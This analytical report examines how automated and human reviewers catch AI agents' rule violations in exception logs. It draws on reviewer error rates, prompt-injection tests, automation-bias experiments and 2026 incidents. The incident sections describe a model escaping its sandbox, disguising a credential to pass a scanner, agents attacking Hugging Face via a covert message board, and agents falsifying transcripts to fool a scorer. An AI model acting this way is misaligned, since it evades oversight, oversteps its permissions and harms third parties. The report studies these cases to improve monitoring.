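An exception log probably contains more hard cases than ordinary traffic because its unjustified entries are mostly ones the agent misjudged. A reviewer of the log could still do better than auto mode did if it had records showing who owned the deleted files. A company should test its own reviewer on its own entries before planning around either percentage.

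Vague instructions also raise the base rate of violations. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, tested Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent without a reviewer on 2,208 instructions of varying clarity. Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. The agents were hardly more reluctant to act when there were signs that a mistake would do wide damage. A company that writes clearer rules should therefore have fewer violations to catch, and the remaining ones should be easier for its reviewer to judge.

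### Later versions and tests

By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving its reviewer more facts about the system. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work in a code project, Claude Code shows the reviewer which files have changed. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code shows the reviewer whether the destination is public or private. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

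The added context seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic changed the reviewer in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate for real use. No published test appears to have repeated the ambiguous requests on the newer version.

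The October 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, which introduced Caper, tested auto mode's procedure with other models. They ran the official Claude Code program with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results don't measure Anthropic's reviewer. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, and in 62.7% of the 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file. In one of those 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote the source code. The reviewer allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

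Replacing auto mode's reviewer with one that read the observed effects of each command lowered these rates to 10.0% and 6.9%, with the same two models in the same program. The large drop on the second set suggests that missing evidence caused most of the harm there. Wu and colleagues didn't test Auto-review because most of the damage would have occurred inside Codex's sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check anything.

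The only direct comparison of the two products concerns prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for recent Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore appears to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost no such attacks to stop. The comparison reflects the agents more than the reviewers, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published it.

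*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of test that could be useful for exception logs. It tests five systems that restrict agents' actions, including auto mode, on tool calls the agent hadn't proposed. For each harmless task, the researchers generated calls that the task didn't need and recorded which ones each system would have allowed. In one task, the agent has to update a rent payment, and a forbidden call uses the same tool to redirect a different payment to a stranger.

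A company could do the same with justified entries from its log. It could change one fact in each, such as the directory, the time or the amount deleted, so that the exception no longer applied, and then count how many of the changed entries the reviewer cleared. These entries would be harder to catch than obviously invented violations, and the company wouldn't have to wait for its agents to make mistakes. It should repeat the test, because Sharma and colleagues found that scores shifted when they asked the same questions again or changed the model making the decisions.

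### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It supports the change partly with a comparison of real sessions from May and June.

Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity tested.

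The difference may well be partly due to the reviewer, but it could also come from how the sessions were selected. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for instance, an attempt that auto mode blocked was enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions.

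Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which would make auto mode look worse because the agent has more opportunities to do harm.

The two modes also apply users' permission rules differently. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but manual approval mode doesn't. Some of auto mode's advantage could therefore come from reviewing commands that nobody checks in a manual session, rather than from better judgement than a person's.

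The grading may also favour auto mode because the grading model could repeat the reviewer's mistakes. The harmful actions left in auto mode sessions are those that the reviewer cleared, often because it mistook a vague remark for consent. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would record that the user had asked for the action, and the session would not count towards the 2.4%. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, covered in a later section, avoids most of these problems because it tested people and the reviewer on the same dangerous commands. A company could get similar evidence from its own log by sending a random share of entries straight to people and comparing how many violations each route finds.

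## Incident reports: what was found in agents' logs, and when

Error rates show how often a reviewer recognises a bad action, but not how long the evidence can stay in a log before anyone acts on it. Several incidents from 2026 give some idea of that delay. None is reported to have involved a formal exception declaration, but the best documented ones left detailed records of agents taking unauthorised actions.

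OpenAI already had a model reading its internal coding agents' sessions soon after they ended. But according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, not on research work such as training and testing.

### A model that kept looking for a way round

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its earlier tests hadn't revealed and paused access.

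In one case, the model had instructions to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. If the model had filed a declaration quoting the benchmark's instructions, the entry would have looked reasonable to any reviewer that hadn't seen the order to use only Slack.

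In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A credential scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI uses this case to argue that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The case only partly supports that argument, because the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner. A reviewer could have caught this by reading that single step and the model's comment on it.

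OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no numbers and no false-alarm rate, and it notes that the model didn't necessarily misbehave the same way in a replay.

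The severity judgments are also open to question. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out and did no damage. A company that graded entries by their outcome would treat that command as minor, and would treat the deletion of "exports-old" the same way if someone happened to have a backup.

The post doesn't say whether a model or a person first noticed these incidents, or how long the model kept running before OpenAI paused it.

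### The warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026, the date of that post, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they had turned an internal service into a message board. OpenAI's report shows that people had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

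| Date | What came to light | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The report doesn't say |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity | A security tool, then responders | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs of a serious intrusion into the internal service | A monitoring system, then responders | Responders rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
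| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | A security tool | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and none of these alerts came from it. Even the 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July. It knew then that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

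OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Neither company had been able to identify the attacker from its own records.

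Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The technical report suggests that poor communication was part of the reason. Responders who investigated on 27 June traced the activity to the test and found agents using a message board. When others repaired the service a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. Tests resumed, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

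OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI makes the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An alert also doesn't guarantee that people will intervene. Two weeks before the attack, people investigated an alert and let the test continue.

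A change to OpenAI's response rules may therefore matter more than the better monitor. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the test would probably have stopped on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the agents were doing something unintended. A company with an exception log could similarly suspend an agent's use of an exception by default until a person has ruled on the escalated entry.

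### What the agents had written

At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' hidden reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

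The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and many seemed generally inclined to help their peers. They recorded all this in reasoning that a monitor could have read at the time.

The messages also show agents looking to one another for permission. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to keep others from interfering with shared tools. One agent that had gained access to a cloud service noted that there were no holds and that the board hadn't prohibited using the service. It seems to have concluded that it was free to explore. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did.

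None of these agents had authority over the systems they were using. But such an agent could truthfully write in an exception log that it had announced its plan and received no objection. A reviewer might accept that as approval unless the clause specifies who can give it.

### A model's reading of the transcripts

Three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Their investigation is a rare example of a model reviewing agents' records after a real incident.

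METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. The model's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance of the model wrote that the first review might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the board and, for all the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved too.

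This resembles the misses that Anthropic found in its own reviewer, which tended to stop checking once it found something that looked like consent. Here the reviewer had more material, including the agent's reasoning, so a fuller record evidently doesn't prevent this mistake. METR doesn't report how often it happened.

The model also missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. But without the model, the investigators couldn't have covered this much material in six days.

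Some of the counts also depended heavily on the question. The model found that at least 20% of agents had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering. A company that asks its reviewer how many agents "misused" an exception could get answers that vary as much unless it defines "misused".

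GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately presented a misleading picture. The section on collusion discusses this risk.

### Records that agents had altered

Checking declarations against the record of commands, as earlier sections recommended, works only if the agent can't change the record. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, METR found that an agent had falsified part of the record. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

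All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. But its search, which also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports may describe different runs or different copies of the records, but neither explains the discrepancy.

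Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because system resets had erased it. They also didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. To find out whether an agent deleted "exports-old" before or after the manager declared an emergency, a company needs a log that records the time of each action and is stored where the agent can't reach it.

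### How much the reports leave out

Other incidents seem to have gone unnoticed for longer. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed in June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in its own tests that dated back to April. Anthropic may have known about these incidents for some time before disclosing them, so its dates give only an upper limit on how long detection took. Neither company's dates show whether a model or a person found the evidence.

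Published incidents probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out the incidents nobody has found yet, which would have the longest delays.

The companies are also reporting on themselves. The dates in the table above come from OpenAI alone, but they are unflattering to the company, which makes them easier to believe. METR's investigation didn't cover how OpenAI detected the incident or responded to it. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

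The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Single entries and sequences

The evidence on whether reviewing actions one at a time works is more mixed than these incidents suggest. After the attack, OpenAI ran Auto-review, which judges individual requests, on records from some of the agents involved. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. Still, if the result holds, much of the problem was that no such reviewer was running at the time.

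Some of the misconduct was visible only when several records were read together. METR found individual messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Anyone reading just one of those runs might have mistaken the experiment for a pointless action or a technical fault, because the reason for it was in other agents' messages. A monitor that reads one agent's whole run, like the one OpenAI built for its long-running model, could make the same mistake unless it also reads the other agents' messages.

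A reviewer could miss similar patterns in an exception log. Suppose an agent uses the emergency exception on 14 nights in a row and deletes 20 gigabytes each time. Every entry might satisfy the clause, and a reviewer that reads them separately would clear them all. Read together, the entries show that the disk is too small or that the agent is using an emergency measure routinely. Or suppose one agent guesses that "exports-old" holds only temporary files and states this as fact in a shared note, which a second agent cites when it deletes the directory. The second agent's declaration would look well supported unless the reviewer found out that the note was a guess.

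Grouping entries can also reveal a fault in the rules or the work. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Many of the agents apparently looked for ways to cheat because they couldn't succeed honestly. If most of a company's exceptions concern one rule, agents may be unable to do their work without breaking it, and correcting the rule would help more than rejecting the entries.

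The threshold formula from the theory section also supports reviewing entries in groups. At a review cost of 10 and a loss of 5,000 per miss, an entry with a 0.15% chance of being unjustified isn't worth a person reviewing by itself, because its expected loss is only 7.5. Fourteen such entries have a combined expected loss of 105. Reviewing them separately would cost 140, but if a person could check them as a group for 40, the review would be worthwhile even without counting what the pattern might reveal.

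Having a model read everything in sequence would be expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although that includes the analysis of the message board and other experiments.

A company could avoid much of that cost by having ordinary code count the exceptions for each agent, rule and directory, and identify entries that rely on another agent's claims. The reviewer would still judge each entry separately, and read a group together only when the count was unusual or a claim came from another agent. The company should also send related escalations to the same person. At OpenAI, different people saw the message board in May and in June, and in July the leaders who needed to know about it did not.

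## Experiments on people who check alongside automated review

A warning helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert about the agents' message board, and the test continued. The threshold formula accounts for this with h, the chance that a person recognises a violation. In the examples so far, h has been either 100% or 20%. The largest recent experiment found a rate below 20%, although its participants had no automated reviewer helping them.

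### People without automated help

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

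The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Some of that decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the planted prompt at random. Either way, testers rarely stopped the dangerous command after 50 prompts. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of ordinary permission prompts. If the testers did the same, then by that point they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one.

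Users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it first described how auto mode worked. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most prompts may be harmless. Users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show whether they approve prompts carelessly, since many may reject a plan because they want a different design. A plan also arrives once, before the work starts, while permission prompts can interrupt the work dozens of times.

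According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these users may have replaced one kind of oversight with another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. People who read an exception log the next morning can't interrupt the agent, because it has already finished.

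### What the testers added to the reviewer's work

Anthropic reports that its reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

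The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for its errors. The 5% comes from only 116 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below the testers' overall rate.

The testers' errors overlapped with the reviewer's much less than two leading models' errors usually overlap with each other. The correlation was only about 0.09 by the formula from the theory section. This independence helped little because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

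A second checker's contribution depends on who makes the final decision. If either the tester or the reviewer could have stopped a command by objecting, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, barely more than the reviewer's 937. If the reviewer had only escalated commands and left the decision to the testers, the testers would have stopped 137, or 13%. An exception log works the second way. At a 15% catch rate, the company's escalation threshold would rise from 0.2% to about 1.4%.

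The 5% matters for audits of cleared entries, which look for violations the reviewer missed. If auditors recognised only one in 20 of these violations, finding none in a sample of 300 cleared entries would rule out only violation rates above about 20%, whereas perfect auditors could rule out rates above 1%.

These percentages may be too pessimistic for an exception log. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known what the project needed. They also saw the dangerous command among ordinary prompts, with no sign that a model had flagged it, whereas a person who receives an escalated entry knows that something may be wrong. The 13.6% describes how people click through prompts rather than what they can do when they investigate. Anthropic also acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action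 carefully.

The study also comes from Anthropic, which makes the reviewer. The published account doesn't give the number of different commands Anthropic planted. If there were only a dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two commands that looked harmless to almost everyone, and the 5% wouldn't apply to other cases. The account also omits how many harmless prompts the testers rejected in the same sessions, so readers can't tell how well the testers separated dangerous commands from harmless ones.

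### Following wrong advice and failing to look

Automation bias can lead to commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the automated system didn't point it out.

For "exports-old", a commission error might occur if the model reviewer escalates the entry because of the amount deleted but wrongly notes that a manager had properly declared the emergency. The person relies on the note without opening the manager's form and approves the exception, although nobody had declared an emergency. An omission error might occur if the model clears the entry and the person scrolls past it in the log because it has no flag.

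*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias, which had usually been studied separately, and explains both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as when an engineer checks escalations between repairs.

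In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compare automation bias and complacency the first time automation fails after a long period of working correctly. They test for automation bias with incorrect advice and for complacency with missing advice. The first failure is especially important for an exception log because people have a long time to get used to trusting a reviewer that is nearly always right.

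Alberdi et al. (2009) use a case study of cancer detection to examine how computer-assisted operators make omission errors. A radiologist in that setting still sees the whole image, including the parts the computer didn't mark. People who handle an exception log may never see the entries the automated reviewer cleared. In that case, the omission results more from a decision by the company than from a lapse of attention, since the company may stop auditing because the reviewer has been reliable so far.

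### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

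| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Assigning senior staff to escalated entries is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

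The fall in accuracy combines two effects, because a wrong suggestion misleads the radiologist and also takes away the help that a right one would have given. To separate them, researchers need to know how people do without any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that had such a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it, so people would have done better with no advice at all. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, according to the review. (This probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.)

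*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning.

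The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the unadjusted drop on them was about 23 points. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed-advice group's average may include people who never read the wrong advice.

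This trial had no group without advice either, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. It suggests that a course on AI's weaknesses isn't enough to protect people from bad advice. Telling a company's staff about the reviewer's error rate, likewise, may not make them check its notes.

By contrast, two results from other trials suggest that people don't simply adopt a model's assessments. In one trial, researchers checked whether doctors had done so with a chatbot that supported patients' referrals from primary to specialist care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either.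 The consultations were real, but the researchers hadn't inserted errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with wrong assessments.

People also sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. The equivalent in exception log review would be people dismissing violations that the model had correctly escalated.

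### Whether a written rationale makes wrong advice more convincing

When a language model explains why it escalated an entry, the explanation could help a person find a mistake in the model's reasoning, or it could make the mistake more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

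The form of the explanation seems to matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked without a model. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

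The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those who saw only a diagnosis. The next table shows how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis, or the first one when the model gave a list. Where there are two numbers, one is for correct explanations and the other for incorrect ones.

| What the radiologist read | Adopted a right diagnosis | Adopted a wrong diagnosis |
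|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

So a reasoned argument for a wrong diagnosis was no more convincing than the bare diagnosis, while a list of options was far more misleading. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, which discourages people from considering anything else. Step-by-step reasoning gives people individual claims to check.

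GPT-4's mistakes depended on the format, which weakens the comparison. It got four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with the list, so the last column compares different cases. When the researchers kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still found an advantage.

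These results suggest that a note on an exception log should go through the clause's conditions in order and link each one to a record. If the note instead listed five possible grounds for an exception, the person might choose the most plausible one without considering that none applied. The links matter as much as the reasoning. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, cite earlier findings that professionals are especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they have little information with which to question them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people rely more on automated advice when it is harder to verify. If the note links to the manager's form, the person is more likely to notice that the form names a different outage.

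The radiologists' behaviour suggests a more hopeful estimate of how people handle escalated entries. The queue from the theory section's 1% log held 83 violations and about 40 false alarms. If people accepted 90% of the reviewer's correct objections and 30% of its incorrect ones, they would stop about 75 of the 83 violations and wrongly reject 12 of the 40 justified exceptions. If they accepted only 15% of correct objections, as the testers did, they would stop 12 violations. In the more hopeful case, people mainly contribute by dismissing false alarms, since the reviewer has already found the violations in the queue, and they can do nothing about the 17 violations it cleared.

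### When violations are rare

In what researchers call the low-prevalence effect, people miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if it is equally easy to recognise. One reason is that people learn from experience how seriously to take a slight suspicion. Someone who has investigated a hundred odd-looking entries and found nothing will need more evidence before investigating the next one.

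A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each entry gives a person an impression of how suspicious it is, measured as a number. For justified entries the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for unjustified ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person rejects every entry above some cut-off k. If π is the share of unjustified entries among those the person reads, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

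k = 1 + ½·ln((1−π)/π)

When half the entries are unjustified, k is 1, and the person misses 16% of the violations. As violations become rarer, the cut-off rises. Applied to the 1% log, the formula gives:

| What the person reads | Share unjustified | Violations missed | Justified entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 1% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| Only escalated entries | 68% | 8% | 27% |
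| Only cleared entries | 0.17% | 99% | almost none |

The person's ability to tell the two kinds of entry apart is the same in every row, and only the cut-off changes. Real people probably don't adjust this much, and most would consider a miss worse than a wrong rejection. But the direction of the change matches what happened with Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones and became less likely to stop it as the harmless ones added up. Boredom or haste could also have caused that decline.

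The second row supports an argument for triage. If a reviewer escalates mostly real violations, the people checking its escalations have reason to expect violations and should miss fewer of them. The same effect is possible in breast cancer screening. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, software that sorts examinations by expected cancer prevalence raises the proportion of cancers in a radiologist's reading list, which may unconsciously change how readily the radiologist flags an abnormality.

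In the model, people who read only escalated entries miss fewer violations because they reject more entries of every kind, including 27% of the justified exceptions. Being readier to reject doesn't make them better at telling violations from justified exceptions. Triage would improve their judgement only if it also led them to examine each entry more closely, which is possible because they have far fewer to read.

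The benefit also shrinks when most escalations are false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 17% of the escalated entries are violations, and the person in the model misses 42% of them instead of 8%. The company can cause the same problem by lowering its threshold for escalation. Suppose it adds the 1,000 most suspicious cleared entries, 10 of them violations, to the 123 already escalated. The share of violations in the queue falls from 68% to 8%. The person then reads about nine times as many entries but catches only 39 of 93 violations, compared with 76 of 83 in the shorter queue.

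This is an extreme case because the person applies one cut-off to the whole queue. The company could avoid most of the loss by putting the doubtful entries in a separate queue, so that people still expect violations in the original one. It could also make clear how much worse a miss is than a wrong rejection. In the model, treating a miss as 99 times as bad exactly cancels the effect of a 1% base rate. The person then misses 16% of the violations again, but also rejects 16% of the justified entries.

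### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

A person who forms an opinion first can compare it with the automated reviewer's instead of starting from the reviewer's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents (doctors in specialist training) rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with an AI system's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the system drew attention to and trusting the system more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the system.

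So people who make their own judgement first can still defer to the model later, and its agreement can reassure them without their looking at the image again. But a company could use the record of their first judgements to see how often people abandon a correct one after reading the reviewer's.

Having people judge an entry before they see the reviewer's notes may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. The company would therefore lose some of the benefit of the reviewer's correct notes to protect people from its wrong ones. That seems worthwhile for irreversible deletions and large payments, where one misleading note could cause a large loss, but probably not for routine entries.

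People checking an exception log can also infer that the automated reviewer flagged an entry because it is in their queue, even if the reviewer's note is hidden. If the company wants them to judge entries without knowing the verdict, it has to mix in entries that the reviewer cleared.

### Mixing in cleared entries

Mixing cleared entries in with the escalated ones also audits them, and people can't dismiss the audit as a formality because they don't know which entries belong to it. But mixing makes violations rarer in the queue. Adding 123 cleared entries to the 123 escalated ones lowers the share of violations from 68% to 34%. In the model, the person then misses 25% of the violations instead of 8%, so about 14 more of the 83 get through.

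Whether this is a good trade depends on how the company uses the audit. A sample of 123 cleared entries from the 1% log would contain a violation only about a fifth of the time, so one month's results would show little about the miss rate. People auditing the cleared entries separately would know what they were reading and expect to find nothing. A company could hide the verdicts for a small part of the queue, add cleared entries there chosen by potential harm, and keep cleared entries out of the rest.

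### Planted entries

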